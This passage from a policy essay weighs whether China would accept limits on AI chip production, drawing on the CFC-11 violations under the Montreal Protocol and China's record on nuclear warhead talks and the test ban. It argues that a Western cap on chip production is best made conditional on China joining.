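The treaty also shows what cheating might look like. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one of the banned chemicals, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although every country said it had stopped production. A year later, measurements from South Korea and Japan let researchers trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the rise to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Investigators had already found Chinese factories using the chemical to make insulating foam because it was cheap. Beijing stepped up enforcement, and by 2019 emissions from the region had fallen back.

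That record is only partly reassuring. The violators seem to have been small firms breaking Chinese law, and the treaty survived. But the world took about six years to notice, even though the chemical leaked into the air and foreign instruments could detect it. AI chips leave no such trace. In six years, a hidden plant making 100,000 H100e a year would produce 600,000, and one making a million a year would produce 6 million, considerably more than China has now. A cap could survive the smaller violation, as the Montreal Protocol did, but probably not the larger one.

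### What China did about nuclear limits

The nuclear record is less encouraging about whether China would accept a lower ceiling than America's. In 2020 the first Trump administration pressed Beijing to join talks on a successor to New START, the treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. China refused, and its chief arms control diplomat, Fu Cong, said China would gladly take part if the United States first came down to its level. New START expired in February 2026, and China still has not accepted any limit on its warheads.

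At the start of 2025 the United States had about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile and China about 600, a ratio of roughly 6 to 1. Beijing wouldn't negotiate over warheads at that ratio, so it is unlikely to accept 26 to 1 in chips, or even 10 to 1, permanently. Fu's answer applied to chips would mean cutting Nvidia's output by 96 per cent to match Huawei's. An equal ceiling at Nvidia's present level would treat both sides equally and let China raise its output to meet it. A halt would also treat both sides' new production equally, but would leave the American stock of chips twelve times as large as China's.

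Beijing has accepted limits on nuclear technology, however. In September 1996 it signed the treaty banning nuclear tests, two months after its 45th and last test. The United States had conducted more than a thousand. The ban applied equally to everyone and placed no limit on how many warheads China could build, and China signed once it had finished the tests it wanted. It hasn't ratified the treaty, but it says it has kept to it. A technology freeze on AI chips might become acceptable in a similar way, once Chinese factories could make the memory and machines they needed. They are unlikely to reach that point before 2030, and by then the freeze would hold back much less.

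The comparison with warheads can mislead, because refusing to negotiate would hurt Beijing more over chips. A few hundred warheads that would survive an attack are enough to deter one, so China could live with a smaller arsenal while it waited. Waiting also did it little harm, because the American stockpile hardly changed while China's nearly doubled in five years. With chips, no amount of computing power is known to be enough, and without an agreed cap China will fall further behind Nvidia until at least 2028.

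That disadvantage disappears if Western countries cap their own production first and invite China to join later. China could then wait, as it did with warheads, while the gap closed by itself. A Western government that wanted China to join would therefore do better to make its own cap conditional on China's, or to have it lapse on an early date unless China had joined.
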